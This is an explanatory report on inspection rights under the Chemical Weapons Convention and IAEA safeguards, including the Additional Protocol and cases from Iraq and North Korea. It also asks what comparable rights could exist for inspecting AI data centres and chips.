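# Independent inspection rights in arms control and in AI governance: the Chemical Weapons Convention, the IAEA Additional Protocol and what exists for AI

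## What an inspection right is, and the two treaty systems compared here

An inspection right, or access right, is a legal claim to enter a place or examine a thing. The inspected party must honour it, either because it agreed to in advance or because the law requires it. Arms control treaties have contained such rights since the Cold War. Most cover places that a state has itself declared, such as a reactor or a missile factory. Two treaty systems also give inspectors a claim to enter places the state has not declared. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), one state can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another. Under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the agency itself can request special inspections and, where a state has accepted an Additional Protocol, short-notice "complementary access".

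Does anyone have, or could anyone have, a comparable right to inspect artificial intelligence? An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run models, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres.

Access rights exist against AI companies but not against states. Some developers voluntarily give outside testers access, and some legislators, notably in the European Union, have given public authorities the power to demand information or access from firms. No treaty in force gives an international inspectorate the right to enter a state's data centres, declared or undeclared.

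### Consent in advance and consent at each visit

International inspectors cannot lawfully enter a country without its consent, so their work normally depends on it. A government that decides visit by visit can refuse for any reason, or delay inspectors until there is nothing left to see, without breaking any rule. Under a treaty, the government consents once, in general terms, before anyone knows which state or building will come under suspicion, and the other parties make the same promise. When a request arrives, the only dispute should be over whether it fits the treaty's terms. If it does, refusing it is a breach, and the other parties may treat it as one.

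Even with a treaty in force, inspectors cannot enter a site if the host government refuses to let them in, because they have no weapons or police. They also depend on the host for visas, escorts and keys. Treaties remove some of these obstacles in advance. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), states with an Additional Protocol agree to accept the inspectors the IAEA designates and to issue them multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year.

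Iran is the current example. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported on 19 November that Iran had not let the IAEA into the nuclear sites Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 since the attacks. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors have also not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared to them in 2025. The IAEA's claim to enter should be least open to dispute at declared sites like these.

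Iran's stated reason is that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to its reply of 2 February, quoted in a report by the IAEA (2026). In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not continue under military threat, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). The practical argument has some force, since a new war that began on 28 February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. The legal argument is harder to sustain. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the European Union says Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, called access "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to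 grant access* (2026).

The inspection right did not get inspectors in, but it changed the significance of Iran's refusal. Because Iran consented in advance, the IAEA can report that it was unable to reach a conclusion about material at several Iranian facilities, and other governments can press the matter as a question of compliance. Without the agreement, Iran would have had no obligation to admit inspectors.

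### Six questions to ask of any access right

Access rights that sound alike can differ greatly in value. Six questions bring out the differences. The nuclear examples below follow Kerr and Nikitin's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, a 2017 memorandum from the US Congressional Research Service.

1. Who may demand access? A challenge inspection under the CWC starts with a request from another member state, whereas a request for complementary access comes from the IAEA.
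2. On what ground? At some locations the IAEA may ask for access to make sure that no undeclared nuclear material is there. At others it needs a question about the state's declaration to resolve.
3. To what? The Additional Protocol extends to uranium mines, and to research sites that hold no nuclear material at all.
4. How soon? The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice for a location outside the sites a state has declared, and at least two hours for certain visits to declared nuclear facilities.
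5. What may be withheld? The host of a challenge inspection may put a shroud over sensitive equipment, as long as it tries to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.
6. What follows refusal? Members of the CWC can limit the rights of a party that fails to put a breach right. They restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported, although Syria's breaches went well beyond turning inspectors away.

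An inspection right can do well on one question and poorly on another. Twenty-four hours is fast, but if the state refuses, the next step Kerr and Nikitin describe is for the Director General to call for a special inspection. That may need the approval of the IAEA's Board of Governors, and by then the 24 hours will have long passed.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention and the OPCW

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war, but it left states free to own them, and many reserved the right to use them in retaliation. The CWC, which dates from 1993 and entered into force in 1997, also bans possession. Under Article I of the treaty (United Nations, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, 1993), a party may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else to do so. It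 must also destroy any it has and the plants that made them.

A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine held to treat water is lawful, for example, but the same chemical is a weapon if its owner means to use it in an attack. An inspector who finds a tank of chlorine therefore still has to establish what it is for and whether the quantity fits that purpose.

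Each new party has 30 days to declare whether it has chemical weapons, how many and where. It must then immediately give inspectors access to them to verify the declaration. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs this system. The Convention had 193 parties in December 2025, according to *Chemical weapons and security threats*, a chapter summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and the OPCW's website gives the same number. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties. According to *Status of Participation*, from India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC), the parties account for about 98% of the world's population and of its chemical industry.

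By 2023 the OPCW had overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, but states may not have declared everything they had. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a programme that outsiders thought had been eliminated by 2016. According to SIPRI, OPCW investigations later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014.

*Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes the three organs that handle compliance. Trapp advised on the negotiations and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years. The Technical Secretariat carries out inspections and establishes the facts. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, interprets those facts and can ask a state to correct a problem by a set date. The Conference of the States Parties, which includes every member, can limit a state's privileges or recommend collective measures.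 The Council and the Conference can each refer a grave case to the United Nations.

The treaty text is vague about who finally decides whether a state has broken the rules. Some negotiators wanted each state to judge for itself, and others expected the Council to decide. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power. The Council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of its members, except that stopping a challenge inspection takes three-quarters.

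### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III obliges them to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Safeguards are the checks the agency uses to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

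The IAEA, founded in 1957, is older than the treaty and also promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also checked more than 24,000 seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container or a door. A Board of Governors with 35 member states oversees the inspectors. All five nuclear-weapon states have seats for 2026–2027, according to Daily Trust's *West Africa* (2026), so they take part in the agency's decisions about access.

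A comprehensive safeguards agreement, which follows the model text INFCIRC/153, covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. Earlier IAEA agreements covered only particular facilities and the material declared there. But Kerr and Nikitin explain that, in practice, inspectors under comprehensive agreements could enter only the facilities that the government had told them about.

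After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA teams working with a United Nations commission uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq that the agency's annual inspections of declared sites had almost entirely missed. According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol* page, the agency then sorted the possible remedies into two groups. It could adopt some at once because existing agreements already allowed them, such as taking environmental samples (swabs that can pick up traces of nuclear material) and using satellite images. Others, such as access to every part of a state's nuclear fuel cycle from mine to waste, went beyond what states had consented to and needed a new legal instrument. The agency's Board approved that instrument, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997.

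An Additional Protocol can only supplement a safeguards agreement. It adds to the information a state must supply and the places inspectors may go. States choose whether to conclude one, but a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must accept the whole model text if it does. The nuclear-weapon states may choose which parts to accept.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists 191 states with some kind of safeguards agreement in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 144 also had an Additional Protocol, 138 of them alongside a comprehensive agreement. The other six are presumably the five nuclear-weapon states and India, whose protocols differ considerably from the model, according to NTI. The 47 states without an Additional Protocol, about a quarter of the total, were under safeguards but not subject to the wider access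 it gives inspectors.

Three non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT still lacked the comprehensive safeguards agreement that the treaty requires. They must have been Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists these three as lacking one at the end of 2024, along with South Sudan, which has not joined the NPT. The European Union noted in June 2026 that Guinea and Somalia had brought both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol into force that year. If nothing else has changed, 140 states now have both, and Equatorial Guinea is the last NPT party without a comprehensive agreement.

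These totals slightly overstate the system's coverage. Thirteen states with very little nuclear material have the original "small quantities protocol", an old form of exemption that suspends the IAEA's right to carry out verification there. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about these states, but they still count as states under safeguards.

### Who the inspectors are

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union sent inspectors to each other's missile plants. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither the OPCW nor the IAEA relies on rival states to inspect each other.

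Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, sort inspectors into three kinds. In party-on-party inspection, states inspect one another, as at Votkinsk. A treaty can also set up its own inspection body, as the CWC did with the OPCW, or delegate the work to an existing one, as the NPT did with the IAEA. Their evidence is a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015, held at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre.

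The kind of inspector is closely related to the number of parties. In bilateral treaties, inspectors come from the other party 95% of the time. Institutional inspectors, who work for the treaty's own body or one borrowed from elsewhere, appear 4.9% of the time in bilateral treaties and 47.4% in multilateral ones. Two governments can manage mutual visits, but coordinating them among hundreds of pairs would be difficult. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring, through cameras, seals and sensors that transmit data back to them, eight to nine times as often as rival states do.

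Under bilateral treaties, states can watch one another with "national technical means", their own satellites and listening posts, as a substitute for inspection. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with these means come from bilateral treaties, so neither the CWC nor the NPT offers a model for such a clause.

The figures show what treaties have usually done more than what they need to do. Thirty-three treaties is a small sample, a single treaty often accounts for several mechanisms, and the bilateral agreements that Andersson Sundén and colleagues name are all between Washington and Moscow. Multilateral treaties also did without institutional inspectors more than half of the time. The three researchers still take the pattern as support for a purpose-built inspectorate in any future multilateral AI treaty.

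Their second reason for such a body is that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. The OPCW's history supports this only in part. Trapp says its procedures worked well until member states fell out over chemical attacks in Syria and in the English city of Salisbury, and then over whether the organisation should name culprits at all. Challenge inspection mixes the models, because the OPCW's own staff would do the inspecting but could not start until one government was willing to accuse another.

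## Checking declared sites, and what such checks cannot show

Most inspections under both treaties begin with a declaration, in which the state lists what it has and where. Inspectors then visit those places to check the list. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) calls a declaration correct when inspectors can account for everything in it, and complete when the state has no other nuclear material or activities that it should have declared.

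A state's declaration can be correct but incomplete, and inspectors who check it visit only the sites it lists. With more visits and better instruments, they can learn more about those sites, but nothing about a site the state never declared.

Inspectors can correctly report that everything they check in a country is in peaceful use even when that country has nuclear weapons. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that the nuclear material and facilities under its safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India and Pakistan have both tested nuclear weapons, and most outside experts believe that Israel has them too. The IAEA's conclusion is still accurate, because its agreements with these three countries cover only particular items, which do not include their weapons programmes.

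Comprehensive safeguards agreements are wider in scope, but the detailed procedures in their model text deal mostly with material that the state has reported.

### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

The model text for comprehensive agreements, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), makes "material accountancy" the main safeguards measure. It works like stocktaking in a warehouse:

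1. The state reports all its nuclear material to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. It also supplies design information for each facility.
2. The IAEA divides each facility into "material balance areas". These are zones in which it is possible to measure everything that enters, leaves or stays.
3. The operator records every movement of material, and the state reports the changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of each month.
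4. At intervals, typically once a year, the operator measures everything in the area. Inspectors check the result by counting items, weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory.
5. The operator and the IAEA compare the amount that the books show with the amount actually there. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor a site between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, they may not need to measure the contents again. If it is broken, they measure the contents, because seals can also break by accident.

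To judge how much missing material matters, the IAEA uses a unit that its safeguards glossary (2022) calls the "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235.

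Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that a significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a bomb, although people often describe it that way. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. The IAEA's figure helps determine how often inspectors visit, because they aim to come often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between inspections. According to Moore, halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections, which the underfunded agency would struggle to pay for. The current figure may therefore leave a gap in safeguards.

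The form of the material also affects how quickly a state could make weapon components. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready would need seven to ten days starting from plutonium metal, but one to three months if the plutonium were still in used reactor fuel.

### A worked material balance

The glossary gives the balance as:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there.

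An imaginary reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, starts the year with 20 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 195 kg. Its books therefore show 25 kg, but at the end of the year the operator measures 23.5 kg.

MUF = (20 + 200 − 195) − 23.5 = 1.5 kg

The 1.5 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF) is probably not a sign of theft, because no one can measure plutonium exactly when it is dissolved in acid or left as residue in pipes. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% (one standard deviation) in closing a material balance. For the 200 kg that passed through the plant, that is 2 kg, so measurement error could easily explain the difference. If someone had also removed 8 kg, the MUF would be 9.5 kg, or nearly five standard deviations, and inspectors would have good reason to investigate.

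The same method works less well at a larger plant. With ten times the throughput and the same 1% uncertainty, one standard deviation is 20 kg, so the annual balance alone would not reveal a loss of 8 kg. Operators can draw up balances more often, and inspectors can rely more on seals and cameras, but confirming that a large plant's declaration is correct remains a matter of probability. Confirmation is easier at most reactors, where the fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count and the MUF should be zero.

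The operator might also cheat. The glossary's examples include overstating shipments, replacing fuel with dummies and borrowing material from another facility during an inspection. This is why the IAEA takes its own measurements as well as checking the operator's records.

Now suppose that the same state has a second, undeclared plant, which separates 20 kg of plutonium from undeclared fuel. None of the four terms in the equation changes, and the MUF at the declared plant is still 1.5 kg. Accountancy could expose the second plant only if that plant used material from the declared stocks. A count of declared AI chips would have the same limitation.

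### Strategic points

Even inside a declared facility, routine inspectors have access under the model text only to the facility's records and to "strategic points", which the IAEA and the state specify in advance. These are the places where inspectors can take the key measurements or install seals and cameras. In principle, the information from all these points together is enough to apply safeguards to the declared material.

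Under the model text, the IAEA must also keep the number, length and intensity of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. It must normally give at least 24 hours' notice before inspecting facilities that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice for most others. It may carry out some routine inspections without notice.

The negotiators set these limits to protect commercial secrets and avoid disrupting the nuclear industry, and they expected inspectors to concentrate on the material most useful for weapons. But an inspector could walk past the same building on every visit and have no routine right to look inside.

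### Routine inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The OPCW's first large task was to verify the destruction of declared weapons. Declared-site inspection suits this task because inspectors can count the munitions and watch until none are left. *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons* (Thränert and Tucker, 2007) lists six states that had together declared about 71,000 tonnes of chemical agent, in nearly 8.7 million munitions and containers. Russia declared 41,000 tonnes, the United States 28,000, and India, South Korea, Libya and Albania the rest.

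Outsiders did not know about the Albanian, Indian and South Korean stockpiles until those governments declared them. A duty to declare can therefore reveal information that other states' intelligence services have missed. But this depends on the government's honesty, and Syria's declaration turned out to be incomplete.

Now that the declared stockpiles have been destroyed, routine inspection mainly checks that the chemical industry is not producing new weapons. The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to the risk they pose and how much industry uses them. It also covers some chemical plants that make nothing on the lists. The thresholds below come from *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021).

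| Category | What it covers | When the state must declare production | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents such as sarin, and ingredients for them, with little or no civilian use | Above 100 grams a year | Systematic, with the closest scrutiny |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry uses in small amounts | Above a set quantity | Routine |
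| Schedule 3 | Chemicals such as phosgene that industry uses in large amounts | Above 30 tonnes a year | Routine |
| Other chemical production facilities | Plants making organic chemicals that are not on any schedule | Above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | The OPCW selects a limited number |

The plants in the last row may be more worrying than their place in the table suggests. Many are small, make different products in batches and can switch between them quickly, so their owners could convert them to weapons production more easily than a large plant with a single product. Bertha wants the OPCW to inspect more of them, as do Thränert and Tucker.

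### A ban by purpose, with checks by list

Whether the Convention bans a toxic chemical depends on what its owner intends to do with it, not on the schedules. This rule is known as the general purpose criterion.

The Convention's negotiators banned chemical weapons by purpose because chemists keep discovering new toxic compounds, so any list of banned substances would soon be out of date. But they based routine inspections on lists, because they thought that monitoring every chemical that someone might turn into a weapon would cost too much and burden industry too heavily. Thränert and Tucker describe this mismatch between the ban and the inspections, and consider it the main problem with the Convention's verification system.

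The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret. The Convention banned them as weapons when it entered into force in 1997, but they were not on any of its schedules of chemicals, so states did not have to declare them and routine inspectors did not look for them. The members added them to Schedule 1 only after someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England in 2018, and the change took effect in June 2020.

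These checks still do not cover chlorine production. German forces released 168 tonnes of chlorine at Ypres in 1915, in the attack that began modern chemical warfare. It is not on any schedule, and because it is not an organic chemical, making it does not put a plant in the table's last category either.

Dual use alone does not rule out a treaty or routine inspections. Many chemicals have both harmless and dangerous uses, and the Convention bans their use as weapons while leaving industry free to use them. The same reasoning applies to the common argument that AI inspection cannot work because the same chips and models serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. The harder problem is deciding what inspectors would measure. The OPCW can compare the type and tonnage of a chemical with the owner's stated purpose, and AI inspectors would need some equivalent.

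### Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's Al Tuwaitha nuclear research centre under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The centre housed the only nuclear facilities Iraq had declared, which were two research reactors and a laboratory for making fuel.

Inspectors later found that Iraq had done secret work in other buildings throughout the site, some of them next to the ones the IAEA was inspecting. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, staff there had separated plutonium, converted uranium into the forms needed for enrichment, and worked on neutron initiators, which help start the chain reaction in a bomb. They had also built and operated equipment for electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses large magnets to enrich uranium.

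The work at Tuwaitha was on a laboratory scale. The larger plants were at sites that Iraq had not declared. Al Jesira converted uranium, Al Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat were for enriching it magnetically, and Al Furat was to produce gas centrifuges, which also enrich uranium. Another plant was for developing and manufacturing the weapons themselves. Al Jesira and Al Tarmiya were operating with nuclear material by the time of the war, while several others were still under construction.

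The inspectors who uncovered all this were working under United Nations Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991, and not under the safeguards agreement. The resolution required Iraq to accept immediate inspections at the sites it declared and at any others that a new UN Special Commission chose. Under the resolution, the IAEA was also to take custody of Iraq's weapons-usable nuclear material and remove it. Iraq accepted these terms after losing a war, so they are a poor guide to what states would agree to in an ordinary treaty.

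The inspectors also relied heavily on other governments' intelligence to know where to look. Before the first team left Vienna, it was briefed on suspect buildings at Tuwaitha and on the site at Tarmiya. The tip correctly linked Tarmiya to enrichment but wrongly identified the method as centrifuges. Further information led the second team to places where Iraq was hiding the magnetic enrichment equipment, and the sixth to a large store of documents about the weapons programme. The IAEA also took swabs from surfaces and analysed single particles, a technique that only national intelligence services had used until then.

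### What the checks in Iraq did and did not miss

Accountancy did much of what its designers intended. Iraq had imported large quantities of uranium ore concentrate from Niger and Portugal, declared them properly and did not misuse them. But it also produced more than 100 tonnes of its own at Al Qaim for the secret programme. Under the agreement, it did not have to tell the IAEA about this material, because the full safeguards procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. Iraq had declared its imported stock correctly, but inspectors could not learn about the Al Qaim material by checking that stock.

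In 2010, Rosenthal and colleagues went further, writing that no state had made a significant diversion of nuclear material under an NPT safeguards agreement. Nobody can count diversions that went undetected, but Iraq's choices fit the claim, since it went to the expense of building a separate supply chain when it already had tonnes of declared uranium.

The record at the declared facilities was not perfect, however. The plutonium Iraq separated came from uranium it had irradiated without reporting it. Irradiating uranium on any useful scale takes a reactor, and the only reactors at Tuwaitha that Rosenthal and colleagues mention are the two under safeguards. If Iraq used one of those, inspectors missed the irradiation at a facility they were checking. Iraq also used small amounts of nuclear material that the IAEA had exempted from safeguards.

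The rules also had gaps. Iraq did not have to report making centrifuge parts, because that work involves no nuclear material, and the countries that sold it specialised equipment did not have to tell the IAEA about the sales. Iraq also had no firm obligation to tell the agency about a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. A government could therefore almost finish a secret enrichment plant without breaking its agreement.

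The IAEA had also made little use of the powers it had. It rarely went back to check that a facility still matched its declared design, and it did not systematically study published information. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the agency may have assumed governments would give it evidence if a state cheated. In the year before the war, several governments were tracking and intercepting Iraq's purchases for its centrifuge programme, but they did not give the IAEA evidence that pointed to a site.

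Such a tip might not have been enough. At least one government suspected Tarmiya before the war. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection there, but officials had come to see such requests as confrontational and thought they needed a compelling case to make one. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have followed up the lead without much stronger evidence. The reforms of the 1990s tried to address this problem.

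## Access the inspectors can demand themselves: special inspections and the Additional Protocol

The special inspection, which the IAEA could have requested at Tarmiya, has been part of the model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements since the Board approved that text in 1971. The procedure has five steps:

1. Under paragraph 73, the IAEA may ask for extra access if it considers the information it has "not adequate for it to fulfill its responsibilities".
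2. Under paragraph 77, the agency and the state consult at once. If the state agrees, inspectors can see information or places outside their routine access.
3. A state that disputes the need for this access can take the matter to arbitration.
4. If the Board considers action "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to act without delay.
5. If the state still refuses, the Board can report it to the UN Security Council.

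Paragraph 73 does not limit which places the IAEA may ask to see, so on paper the agency has had a claim to enter undeclared sites for over fifty years.

After the discoveries in Iraq, Director General Hans Blix asked the Board in a November 1991 paper to confirm the agency's right to make special inspections. The paper also listed possible sources of tips about undeclared sites, including scientific journals, export records and other governments' intelligence. On 25 February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right, but added that special inspections "should only occur on rare occasions". Rosenthal and colleagues cannot tell from the record whether the governors expected few violations or wanted the agency to use the power only as a last resort.

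The Board's decision also did not mention intelligence from other governments, though inspectors can hardly ask to see a secret site unless someone tells them about it. Germany and Belgium complained about the omission, and Germany insisted that the Director General could use all the information available to him, whatever its source.

### Romania and North Korea

The IAEA carried out its first special inspection in Romania in 1992. The Romanian government had asked for it to clarify nuclear work that a previous government had carried out, so the case shows little about how the right works against a government that wants to keep inspectors out.

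North Korea was the first real test. Its safeguards agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, and the country soon sent the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. It also declared several facilities at Yongbyon, including a small reactor and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a large plant for separating plutonium from used fuel.

North Korea said it had run the plant only once, on a few dozen damaged fuel elements, and had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium. The IAEA analysed samples of the plutonium and swabs from the sealed cabinets where staff had handled it. The results pointed to several runs. North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had declared, but inspectors could not tell how much. The United States suspected that North Korea had unloaded up to a full reactor core in 1989 and reprocessed the fuel.

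Waste from the plant could help settle the question. American satellite images showed two undeclared structures nearby that looked like waste stores and that North Korea had apparently tried to disguise. The IAEA had previously been reluctant to accept outside intelligence. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the governors were "stunned to silence" when IAEA staff showed the images to the Board.

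The IAEA asked to visit both structures. North Korea refused, saying they were military facilities with no connection to the plant. Blix then formally requested a special inspection, and North Korea rejected that too. For the first time, the Board used its power to demand a special inspection without delay. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT. The Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

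The Council called on North Korea to comply but could not force it to. The United States then negotiated with North Korea directly. Under the resulting Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its facilities at Yongbyon under IAEA supervision.

The special inspection request did not get inspectors into either structure, but it turned a technical discrepancy into a formal finding of non-compliance within about a year of the first inspections. The IAEA had unusually good evidence, however, partly from swabs taken inside a declared plant and partly from American satellites, and the suspect structures were close to facilities that inspectors were already visiting. The agency would have had much less to show the Board if the secret plant had been in another part of the country.

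### Why the right was hard to use

When the IAEA requests a special inspection, it is saying that it cannot rely on what the state has told it. Even an innocent government may resent this and resist, so IAEA officials wanted a compelling case before asking. To make one, the Director General may have to persuade another government to let him show its intelligence to the Board. The IAEA is therefore least likely to request a special inspection when suspicions are new and evidence is thin, even though a visit would be most informative then.

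South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and let the IAEA visit any place the agency considered necessary, so inspectors could investigate without having to make an accusation. They examined a shaft built for nuclear tests in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance. Their questions contributed to the government's decision to reveal, in 1993, that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The IAEA later found no sign that South Africa's list of nuclear material was incomplete. But South Africa gave this access voluntarily, and a government still hiding weapons would be unlikely to do so.

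Reformers in the 1990s wanted inspectors to have some of this access routinely. In December 1995, Germany argued that the IAEA didn't need new powers for serious cases because special inspections were already an effective tool. It said the agency needed a new "safeguards culture" instead. Germany had a point, since nothing in paragraph 73 prevented the agency from requesting special inspections more often. However, the Board had said less than four years earlier that it expected such requests to be rare.

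### Programme 93+2

In late 1993 the IAEA's secretariat, its permanent staff, began a study of how to strengthen safeguards. The study was called Programme 93+2 because its proposals were due within two years. The secretariat called the measures it could adopt under existing agreements "Part 1" and those that needed new legal authority "Part 2".

Part 1 included remote monitoring, the study of published information, and environmental sampling wherever inspectors already had access. In February 1992, before the programme began, the Board had called on states to give the IAEA design information about a new nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it, rather than 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

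Governments disagreed about how much the existing agreements allowed. In 1995 Spain suggested reading them in light of their purpose, on the grounds that if the IAEA had a duty to verify that states had declared everything, it must also have the means to do so. Egypt preferred a restrictive reading. The secretariat was cautious because each agreement was a contract with a particular state, which the agency could not reinterpret alone. States could also volunteer for extra measures, but they could later withdraw their permission, so a new legal instrument would be more stable.

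By creating a new right for the states that accept it, the IAEA made it harder to claim that the old agreements already included that right. Rosenthal and colleagues think the existence of the Additional Protocol suggests, politically if not also legally, that the IAEA does not have the same powers in states without one.

In February 1993 the secretariat also suggested copying several features of the newly agreed Chemical Weapons Convention, including access to more places and multiple-entry visas for inspectors. A group of outside experts that advises the Director General made a similar recommendation. Germany worried that the agency would look like an "international police force", and India worried that the inspectors would become "police on the prowl".

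Some proposals were dropped before the formal negotiation. One would have made states describe the commercial, industrial and military premises near their nuclear sites. Others covered dual-use industrial equipment and routine checks on imports. Brazil also objected to giving inspectors access to every manufacturer that a state declared. One Brazilian installation bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, many of which also worked in other industries, and all of them might have become open to inspection.

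### The negotiation of 1996–97

A committee open to all IAEA members negotiated the text between July 1996 and April 1997, starting from the secretariat's draft. Countries such as Germany and Japan, which had large nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons, would be subject to the new access, so they wanted to limit the burden and have the nuclear-weapon states accept part of it. Rosenthal and colleagues cite the researcher Oliver Meier, who wrote that Germany changed its position only after President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl.

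Delegates argued most about what grounds inspectors needed to ask for access. Japan, Brazil, Egypt and others wanted to allow it only when the IAEA had a question about a state's declaration or had found an inconsistency in it. Brazil wanted the inconsistency to be "significant". Australia, Sweden and the United States replied that this would defeat the purpose. The American delegation argued that inspectors needed largely unrestricted access at nuclear sites to make sure no one was using other buildings for secret work. Under the compromise, inspectors can ask for access to places with nuclear material without a prior question, but need one elsewhere.

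The other major dispute was over private property. Governments already closely regulated places with nuclear material, but the new access would also cover laboratories and factories over which they had much less control. Germany wanted states to be able to take account of their constitutional rules on property and searches. Australia and others answered that a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for not complying with a treaty it has signed. The secretariat had already warned that making the duty to supply information subject to national law would let states avoid the protocol by passing legislation.

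Under the solution Britain proposed, a state that is unable to provide access to a place that has no nuclear material must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA by other means. The chairman described this as a serious obligation, but Mexico thought the phrase, which also appears in the rules on declarations, was too vague and might create loopholes. The IAEA and a state could disagree about whether the state is unable to open a building and whether its alternative is good enough. Since private companies own many of the data centres used for AI, negotiators of an AI treaty would probably face the same dispute.

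### The wider declaration

Under Article 2 of the Model Additional Protocol, known as INFCIRC/540, a state must declare much more than its nuclear material and the facilities that use it. Its declaration must also cover:

- the buildings on each nuclear site
- uranium mines, and certain nuclear material and waste outside normal safeguards
- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, if the government funds, specifically authorises or controls it
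- the manufacture of certain specialised equipment, much of it for enriching uranium
- exports of specialised nuclear equipment
- approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

For private research without nuclear material, the state only has to make every reasonable effort to report work on enrichment, reprocessing and the treatment of certain wastes. It does not have to report private research on reactor design, for example. The equipment lists also leave out dual-use items and anything used to turn nuclear material into a weapon.

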